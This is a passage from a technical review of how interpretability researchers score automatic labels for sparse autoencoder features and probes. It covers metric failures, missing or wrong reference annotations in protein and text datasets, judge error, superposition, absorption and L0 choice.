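Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly selects half of the inputs that fit the correct label and marks them as not fitting, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of inputs marked as fitting by adding random ones, as if the label were too broad. A metric passes a test if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both on real networks and on idealised ones. Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests.

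| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU, area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Fail missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Fail extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman rank correlation (with either kind of sampling) |
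| Borderline | WPMI (based on mutual information), inverse AUPRC |

Most failures occur because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and its label fits those texts and an equal number of others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that the label covers (100%) and the share of other texts that it excludes (99.9%). The label scores 0.9995, although half the texts that fit it do not activate the feature. Its IoU is 0.5. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, so a label that is twice as broad as it should be can still score nearly perfectly on either.

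Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. Simulation usually uses a "top-and-random" mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. Correlation passes both tests on ordinary samples but fails the extra-labels test on this mixture. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains a result in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), where GPT-4's labels had relatively low F1 scores despite very high simulation scores.

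Generated texts have the opposite bias. If the pet neuron is labelled "dog", every generated text is about dogs, and the neuron fires on all of them. FADE's clarity score would therefore not reveal that the label is too narrow, but its purity score would, because natural texts about cats would also rank near the top.

### Why labels come out too broad

Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the labelling model will probably label the feature "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score because the data contain no counterexample. An auditor who later sees the feature stay off for "Dear Tom" might conclude that the network failed to recognise the name.

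Rare counterexamples help little, because a random sample will probably miss them. If one text in 10,000 contains "Tom" without "Hello", a sample of 100 random non-activating texts has about a 1% chance of including one. Researchers have known that labels can be too broad since the method began. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of their team, with finding a "don't stop" neuron and noticing that explanations were too broad.

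To check their own labels, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn a subset of them into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a program can apply exactly, and then compared the matches with the real activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it suits features that fire on particular words or punctuation marks, as many of theirs did, but it can't test a label such as "sarcasm", which has no regular expression. Some of the labels that passed may also be too broad. For example, if a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", a regular expression for "Tom" still gets a perfect score when every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello".

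Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were often too narrow, while labels based on the whole range could be too broad. Changing which activating texts the labelling model reads therefore doesn't solve the problem. The model also needs near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For image models, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) finds that showing the labelling model contrasting examples produces more specific labels. Near misses also make the scoring stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests finished labels on texts that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one.

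Another option is to find out which words caused the activation. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) trace the contributions that reach a feature from earlier tokens and show the labelling model only the tokens that mattered. For the "Tom" feature, this should reveal the role of "Hello" even without a counterexample.

Researchers can also test a label by changing a text's wording while keeping its meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this with English paraphrases, Russian originals, and Serbian versions in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. If a label names only the content, the feature should fire on every version. A failure to fire does not prove the label wrong, because some features also do not fire on new passages that closely resemble their own examples.

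### What else affects the score

A scoring model might do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

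Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. When the marks on the non-activating excerpts were placed at random instead, the rule's score fell to 0.880, much closer to the models' 0.838. The language models also rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it conflicted with the right answer, so there is little sign that they used it. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can beat it. A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with the labels shuffled between features. On excerpts that Chen cut at random positions, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

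A label's score also depends on which texts are used to test it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from stable differences between features. Detection scores had a reliability of 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another when the labels were reworded, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when new activating examples were drawn from the same data. Average scores changed little under most conditions, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict.

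An auditor should therefore score a feature on several draws before relying on its label. A minimum label score can still be useful. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove the property named in a label, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's estimated importance. In all six set-ups, the change matched the estimated importance more closely when they kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7.

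### Labels from effects, and labels in a stricter language

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that promotes words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. If an auditor labels it "reputation" and checks whether the text so far mentions reputation, many correct activations will look false. The right reference standard for this feature is the text likely to follow.

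*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares two ways of finding how a feature affects a model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes. The other strengthens the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list.

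Labels from inputs were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and labels from outputs at predicting the effects of steering it. Combining the two generally worked best. For example, an adequate description of one feature needs both what it fires on, texts about business competition, and what it promotes, the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, described complementary aspects of the feature for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the other 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. Two labels can therefore both pass and still give an auditor different ideas of what counts as an error. *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps the two labels separate,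 asks for explicit exclusions in the input label, and has a language model rate how well the evidence connects them.

Vague wording causes further disputes. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free text with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. Labels can combine these in sequence or restrict them to a context, so that a colour counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The language can distinguish the broad label from the correct one in the earlier example:

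- `[:symbol Tom:]` matches "Tom" anywhere.
- `[:symbol Hello:][:symbol Tom:]` matches it only after "Hello".

These labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. They make a missing condition easier to notice, but the labelling model still has to infer the condition from its examples.

### When the judge is wrong one time in ten

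Even with a good label, a judge, usually another language model, has to decide which activations fit it. Suppose a feature labelled "legal text" fires on 1,000 texts, of which 950 fit the label and 50 do not, and the judge is wrong about 10% of each group. It flags 45 of the 50 misfits, but also 95 texts that fit. Only 45 of the 140 flagged texts, or 32%, are real misfits.

An error rate of 10% is realistic. When Puri and colleagues compared raters, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o on 88.6% of texts. Both models may have been wrong about some of those texts, so this figure doesn't directly measure the error rate.

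A second judge can recheck the 140 flagged texts to reduce these false flags. If it has the same error rate as the first judge but makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 40 of the 45 real misfits and only about 10 of the 95 false ones. The gain is much smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

| Judgement | Real misfits flagged | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
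| One judge | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Second judge, independent mistakes | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Second judge, repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47% |
| Second judge, repeats all of them | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Two models that read the same short excerpt and the same ambiguous label may well misjudge the same texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, models from two companies write labels and test each other's, so at least no model scores its own labels. Giving the second judge different information, such as a longer excerpt or a list of exclusions, may do more to make its mistakes independent of the first judge's. Re-judging only the flagged texts also cannot recover the five misfits that the first judge missed.

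An auditor who needs only the number of misfits can correct for the judge's mistakes. If *e* is the error rate and *q* the share of texts flagged, the true share of misfits is

$$m = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With *q* = 0.14 and *e* = 0.10, this gives the correct 5%. But if the auditor mistakenly used an error rate of 12%, the estimate would fall to 2.6%, and at 14% it would be zero. So when misfits are rare, slightly overestimating the judge's error rate can reduce the estimate to zero.

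### From a mismatch to a fault in the model

Suppose 50 texts still do not fit the label "legal text" after careful re-judging. Either the label or the feature could be wrong. The auditor should test the label first, by comparing it with the rival description written down beforehand ("numbered instructions") and any others that the misfits suggest. The comparison should use fresh texts, including contracts without numbered clauses, for which the two descriptions predict opposite results. If a rival predicts the activations better, the label was wrong.

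Automatic scoring is not yet good at detecting features with noisy activations. In *DECODE* (2026), an automatic baseline detected only 10% of the features that the reference labels put in this category, and it classified 58% of all such features as well explained.

If "legal text" still predicts the activations best on the fresh texts, the activations that don't fit the label are evidence of a model error, but not enough to establish one. The auditor also needs an independent source to confirm that the texts producing those activations contain no legal language, and a sign of the false legal content in the model's own activity that doesn't depend on this dictionary. To show that an activation also caused a wrong output, the auditor would have to change the activation and see whether the output improves.

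## Checking the reference data before blaming the model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. One feature activates on a single amino acid inside the Nudix box, a short pattern that recurs in many proteins. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of what is known about each protein. Based on Swiss-Prot alone, the activation on the remaining protein would count as an error. But the sequence around that activation closely resembled the annotated examples, and a second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the same protein.

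InterPro shows only that the protein contains the motif somewhere. The evidence for its location is that the region where the feature fired resembles other Nudix boxes. Together, these findings make a missing annotation much more likely than a model error. Simon and Zou found a similar gap in the annotations for a feature that detects the peptidase S1 domain. They also used a third feature to suggest binding sites in proteins that had no binding-site annotations, but those sites still need validation, so an auditor should count such cases as undecided, not as successes.

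Gaps of this kind are not rare. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) compared features with more than 20 annotation sources and identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a classification of protein structures.

Annotations can also make a feature seem to miss what it detects. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Swiss-Prot annotates the whole region, so the feature appeared to detect only 1.1% of it. When Simon and Zou counted domains instead of amino acids, the feature detected every domain.

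### The same activity against sparse and dense labels

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing labels can distort a score. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal activity to detect which parts of the amino-acid chain form helices or strands. They tested probes rather than single dictionary features, but a missing label creates false positives for both.

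The study used two sets of labels. The first came from Swiss-Prot, which supplied labels for 99 of the study's 486 proteins. Swiss-Prot records helices and strands only in regions that experiments have characterised, so most residues (the amino acids in a chain) have no label. The second, dense set came from DSSP, a program that assigns every residue to a helix, a strand or neither. PDB-REDO's *DSSP* page explains that the program works out these shapes from the positions of the atoms rather than predicting them.

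| | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against Swiss-Prot | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| F1 against DSSP | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Swiss-Prot false positives that DSSP confirms | 90% | 61% |
| Base rate among residues without a Swiss-Prot label | 36% | 10% |

For these F1 scores, precision is the share of the probe's detections that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled helices or strands that the probe detects. (The earlier tests reversed these roles by treating the label as the prediction.) Scoring against Swiss-Prot treats a residue without a helix label as "not a helix", so every unrecorded helix that the probe detects counts as a false positive.

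The third row is stronger evidence of this than the difference in F1, because it follows up the individual false positives. For helices, nine in ten were correct by the dense standard (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). For strands, 61% were correct according to DSSP (55% to 66%), and the rest were still errors after the change of labels.

These percentages have to be compared with the base rates. If a probe had picked unlabelled residues at random, DSSP would still have classified 36% of them as helices. The helix probe's actual rate was 2.5 times its base rate, and the strand probe's was about six times its base rate. So the strand probe improved more on chance, even though more of its detections were wrong.

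An illustrative calculation shows the effect on precision. Suppose a feature flags 1,000 residues as helices and the database annotates 300 of them, giving a precision of 0.30. If 90% of the other 700 are really helices, that adds 630 correct detections, and precision rises to 930/1,000, or 0.93. In general, if *p* is the precision against the annotations and *c* the share of apparent false positives that are really correct,

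$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p + (1-p)\,c$$

| Share of the 700 that are really helices | Corrected precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| 36%, the base rate for helices | 0.55 |
| 61%, as in the strand result | 0.73 |
| 90%, as in the helix result | 0.93 |

The second row shows that precision would nearly double even for a feature that did no better than chance on the unannotated residues, so a large correction is not by itself evidence that a feature is good.

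Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds on what the model represents. That conclusion is safe for precision if the existing annotations are correct. It is less certain for recall, because experimenters may have characterised the easier helices first, and a probe could do worse on the rest.

### Where the dense labels come from

DSSP needs atomic positions, which in this comparison came from AlphaFold, another model that predicts protein structures. The dense labels are therefore only as good as AlphaFold's predictions, and those predictions also need to be checked against a reference standard.

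The two models are also not independent. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, report that for the first 53,000 of 68,000 training steps, half of Boltz-1's training structures came from a set of about 270,000 assembled by the OpenFold project. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenProteinSet*, say they predicted the structures in that set using AlphaFold2's weights. Boltz-1 may therefore have learned some of AlphaFold's mistakes, which would look correct when checked against labels from AlphaFold.

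As a control, Jedryszek and colleagues applied DSSP to Boltz-1's own predicted structures. Helix F1 was only about 0.06 to 0.08 higher than with the AlphaFold labels, and strand scores were slightly lower. Disagreement between the two models therefore cannot explain why scores against Swiss-Prot were so much lower.

The control does not establish that either model is right about the protein. If Boltz-1 wrongly predicts a helix, a probe that reads "helix" from its activity will agree with the predicted structure, and both will be wrong. Scoring against a model's own output tests whether its internal activity is consistent with that output, which can help locate an error. It does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. In the same study's steering experiments, adding an accurate strand direction did not produce more strands.

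An auditor could check whether the protein really has a helix by running DSSP on structures determined by experiment. The training set included Protein Data Bank structures released before 30 September 2021, so later ones would make a fairer test. Experimental structures contain errors too, and some have a resolution too low to determine the position of every atom, so even they are not a perfect standard.

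In practice, the auditor can stop at a source whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the resulting bias depends on whether the two tests tend to err in the same direction on the same patients. Suppose that 140 of the 700 unannotated residues are not in helices, and that the second source shares the model's mistake on half of them but makes no others. It will confirm the 560 residues that are in helices and 70 that are not. The auditor will again calculate a precision of 0.93, but the true figure is 0.86.

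Swiss-Prot's experimental labels are sparse but depend less on prediction models, while the AlphaFold labels are complete but come from a model related to Boltz-1. It is better to use both. The AlphaFold labels can give a rough estimate of how many apparent errors are due to labels missing from Swiss-Prot, and a sample of those cases can then be checked against experimental structures.

### Labels that are wrong or too loose

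Labels can be wrong as well as missing. CoLA is a standard set of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text but also fired on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which did look ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the official labels, whereas an earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement.

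The difference between 25% and 13% calls for caution because some of the extra disagreement may come from the judges' own mistakes, and language models may share misconceptions about grammar with the model under study. Finding the mislabelled sentences also did not require the dictionary, since a plain logistic regression on the model's activity pointed to the same kind of mislabelled sentences.

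Interpretability researchers' own labels can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model trained to explain features. A language model judged its explanations by comparing them with automatically written labels. An analysis of the apparent errors attributed 43.5% to poor reference labels and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that fire too rarely to characterise easily, and 27% were straightforward errors by the explaining model.

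Some labels are accurate but record something different from what a feature detects. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Someone asking about PhD applications might mention Europe without tagging it, so a Europe feature that fires on the post looks like a false positive. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a score that penalises false positives heavily, which favours a high threshold. A topic then has to come up often in a post before the feature counts as on, which is closer to what a tag means.

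Correcting for faulty labels doesn't always lower a model's measured false-positive rate. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked models that process images and text whether objects in photographs had certain properties, such as being made of steel. They counted a yes as a false positive when the dataset said no. These are errors in answers rather than feature activations, but both are judged against reference data that may be wrong. The table gives false-positive rates before and after the researchers removed cases they attributed to faulty annotation.

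| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Ceramic | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Rubber | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Paper | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Leather | 26.0% | 26.0% |

Steel and rubber looked equally bad before the correction, which removed almost all the steel errors but none of the rubber errors. The unchanged rubber rows make the steel result more credible because they show that the researchers' check did not remove every error.

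The 4.5% error rate may still be too low. Zhang and colleagues excused 18 of the 20 steel errors because the objects were "visually metallic", but an aluminium pan is metallic too. If the question is whether the object is steel, some of those 18 answers were wrong. The percentages also imply that the excused images stayed in the total, so the rate fell from 20 in 44 to 2 in 44. If those images do show steel, they should not count as negative examples, and the rate becomes 2 in 26, or 7.7%.

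### Re-checking without favouring the model

Re-checking the labels only where the model appears to be wrong can raise its score but cannot lower it. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that it is generally not recommended because it produces biased estimates. Modified versions also re-test some of the cases where the test and the reference agree, but how much of the bias this removes is not yet clear.

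The helix example shows how much re-checking only the false positives can bias recall. Suppose the 1,000 flagged residues come from a set of 5,000, and the database annotates 300 helix residues among the flagged ones and 100 among the other 4,000. Recall against the annotations is then 300/400, or 0.75. Re-checking the false positives adds 630 detected helix residues and no missed ones, so recall appears to rise to 930/1,030, or 0.90. But if 36% of all 4,600 unannotated residues are helix residues, there are 1,656 of them, and the feature missed 1,026. True recall is then 930/2,056, or 0.45, so the partial check moved the estimate further from the true value.

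A fairer procedure has four steps:

1. Sample at random from all four groups: feature on or off, with the annotation present or absent. Sample across many proteins or documents, because neighbouring residues or words often share the same mistake.
2. Mix the samples, hide the activations and the original annotations, and have adjudicators judge each case against a second source. Give them the definition of the property written down beforehand, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
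3. Compare the apparent errors with similar unannotated cases chosen without regard to the feature, to find the base rate.
4. Weight each group by its real size and report a range.

Hiding the activations matters because adjudicators who know that the "legal text" feature fired on a soup recipe may search it for a copyright notice more carefully than they would search other recipes. The second source must also be independent of the feature. If curators used the activations of Simon and Zou's binding-site feature to fill gaps in a database, that database could no longer be used to test the feature fairly.

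The base rate depends on which cases count as similar. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features described as firing where a protein binds zinc. The features fired on histidine and cysteine, two amino acids that often bind zinc, so even a simple histidine detector would fire on zinc sites more often than expected from a base rate over all residues. They therefore compared the activations only with other histidines and cysteines, and four zinc features still fired on annotated zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected from that background. Across the 17 features that passed an earlier test of coherence, every claim about the amino acid held up, but only 11 of 16 testable claims about its context did.

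The range should reflect what the adjudicators could not decide. Suppose they examine 100 of the 700 apparent errors, confirm 85 as helices, reject 5 and cannot settle 10. The corrected precision is then between 0.895, if all the undecided cases are errors, and 0.965, if none are. Sampling error adds up to about 0.05 on either side, and more if many of the residues come from the same few proteins. Both figures also depend on the annotations of the other 300 residues being correct, which the sample from that group can test.

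Recall is harder to estimate when the property is rare, because a random sample may contain no unannotated cases of it. The auditor may then have to report precision alone. If no source is reliable enough to serve as the standard, the auditor should report rates of agreement instead of accuracy, as *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends for laboratory tests.

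In the helix example, the adjudicators' results suggest that about 35 of the 700 apparent errors are definite mismatches and another 70 are unresolved. The 35 mismatches are the most likely to come from a fault in the model or the dictionary.

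## Telling the dictionary's mistakes from the model's

The 35 mismatches left in the helix example could come from the protein model or from the sparse autoencoder. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because features overlap inside the network, so even a careful reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

### How overlapping features interfere

A layer that holds *n* numbers per token has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Under superposition, a network represents more features than that, so some of their directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's activity **h** as a sum of feature directions **v**ᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength *a*ᵢ:

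$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

To read feature *j*, one takes the dot product of the activity with **v**ⱼ. If every direction has length one, the result is

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference, the sum of every other feature's strength times its overlap with *j*.

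Suppose the onion soup recipe activates ten cooking features at strength 1, and each of their directions has an overlap of 0.05 with the "legal text" direction (an angle of about 87°). The recipe has no legal content, so *a*ⱼ is zero, but the reading is 10 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is half the reading that legal content at strength 1 would give without interference.

This happens only if the overlaps all point the same way. If each were equally likely to be +0.05 or −0.05, the typical size of the reading would be about 0.16, and all ten would be positive only once in 1,024 cases. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, features that often occurred together tended to be arranged so that they interfered little with each other. These false readings should therefore be more common on inputs that combine features in unusual ways.

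Whether the 0.5 is the model's error depends on what later layers do with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a network can learn negative offsets that suppress small readings. Suppose a later neuron subtracts 0.6 from the reading and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs zero for the soup recipe, so this part of the network doesn't treat the recipe as legal text. A researcher whose probe counts any reading above 0.3 will still report legal text, but that is the researcher's mistake. If the neuron subtracts only 0.3, it passes on 0.2 and the model has made an error. Both can happen in the same network, because one neuron's offset may suppress a reading that another neuron passes on. A dictionary also has offsets, and nothing in its training makes them match those of the later layers.

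### Adversarial examples

An attacker can cause much more interference than ordinary inputs do. A tiny change to an image can slightly strengthen many features chosen for their overlap with a target feature, until the total interference exceeds the offset that normally suppresses it. Gorton and Lewis add that the resulting false activations feed into the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. This explanation competes with Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label.

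Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. When they made the features rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, but they found that dictionaries reconstructed the activity of more robust versions more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that better reconstruction could have other causes, and cites a study that used a different measure and found that the number of features sometimes rose with robustness.

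Stevinson and colleagues worked with networks simple enough that they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps alone. A standard search found attacks that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed. In larger image classifiers, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps between the classes. Across attacks, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions.

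In these attacks the interference changed the answer, so the error was the model's. The studies don't show how often interference causes false activations on ordinary inputs. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they allow for other causes.

### Absorption: a general feature stays off

A dictionary can also create errors that have no counterpart in the network. Absorption occurs when a general feature stays off because a more specific one also represents the general information. In an example adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the network has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short". "Song" activates only the S direction, and "short" activates both, always at strength 1. The table compares two dictionaries under a sparsity penalty of strength times direction length.

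| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" on "song" | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuilding error on either word | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the direction of the "short" feature is the sum of the two original directions, so this one feature rebuilds the activity by itself. That sum has length √2, which gives the penalty of 1.41. The encoder of the S feature subtracts the "short" direction, so it outputs zero on that word. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, but training favours the absorbing one because its penalty is lower. An auditor who sees the S feature stay off might conclude that the network lacks information about how "short" is spelled, even though the network's activity contains that information in full.

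The same thing happens in a real model. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, a feature for words beginning with S agreed well with a supervised probe (F1 of 0.81). But it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. In a wider set of dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size. That figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand and covers only first-letter spelling.

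### Hedging and the wrong number of active features

A dictionary with fewer features than the network can lower its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together, a fault called hedging. Suppose the network represents "legal text" along (1, 0) and "numbered steps" along (0, 1). Contracts usually have both, so a dictionary with room for only one feature might learn the direction between them, (0.71, 0.71). A researcher who has looked mostly at contracts labels this feature "legal text". A contract with activity (3, 3) activates the feature at 4.2, and a soup recipe with numbered steps and activity (0, 3) activates it at 2.1. The network correctly represented the recipe as having numbered steps and no legal content.

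*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the network correctly.

Similar mixing occurs when a dictionary is large enough but too few of its features can be active at once. L0 is the average number of active features per token, and researchers often treat it as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with artificial activity made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained dictionaries with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

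With L0 set to 11, the dictionary learned the true features exactly. At 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but at 5 every feature was affected, the common ones most. Yet with L0 at 5, the learned dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than one built from the true features (4.88). Choosing the dictionary that reconstructs best would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 partway through training recovered the true features, but dictionaries that began at 2 and were raised to 11 kept many wrong ones.

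A low setting also mixes a negative component of one feature into another when the two rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature with a negative component of "Harry Potter". Such a feature might stay off for an essay on French poetry that mentions Harry Potter.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, but mixing makes the dictionary's directions more alike, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 in the artificial data. In two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes built on the dictionaries also worked best around that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because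 the average sometimes barely changes over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features in a Gemma dictionary seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

### How often good features stay off

In Tian and colleagues' sensitivity study, about 6% of the features with good label scores fired on at most half of the new texts written to resemble their examples. GPT-4.1-mini wrote these texts from 15 short excerpts per feature, without seeing the label. In early trials, adding the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too broad.

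The human judges who found the failed texts nearly as convincing as real excerpts did not know where each text came from. This blinding is important because at least one judge was a study author. The judges rated 102 texts: 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real excerpts that activated it, and 16 texts generated for some other feature. They called only one of the 62 failures unrelated to the feature's examples. They rated all 16 texts from other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they were not approving everything.

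The 6% applies to fairly common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 at about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 at a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not establish why each feature stayed off.

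### Scores that a partly random dictionary can match

A high score on the usual tests doesn't rule out these faults. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features and trained four types of dictionary on it. When they made some features much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, a Top-*k* autoencoder, recovered 43%.

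They then trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three partly random baselines. One froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder at its random starting values, and the third let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. All other parts trained normally.

| Score | Trained dictionary | Baseline |
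|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test swaps feature strengths between two inputs. For instance, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

The results are less damaging than the table suggests, because much of the close match comes from the third baseline. With the decoder completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the causal editing score to about 0.6. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even so, a dictionary with a completely fixed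 decoder matched the trained one on single-feature detection at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Some of the differences in the table are also too small to interpret. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) repeated the standard tests on one dictionary with different random seeds. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 for single-feature detection, so 0.72 and 0.69 may be the same. The threshold for label scores was 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real but small. Chanin also found that two other common scores, which measure how removing features affects a probe, could fall as a dictionary trained for longer, and recommended dropping both. The most reliable test was a version of concept detection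 that uses 113 datasets.

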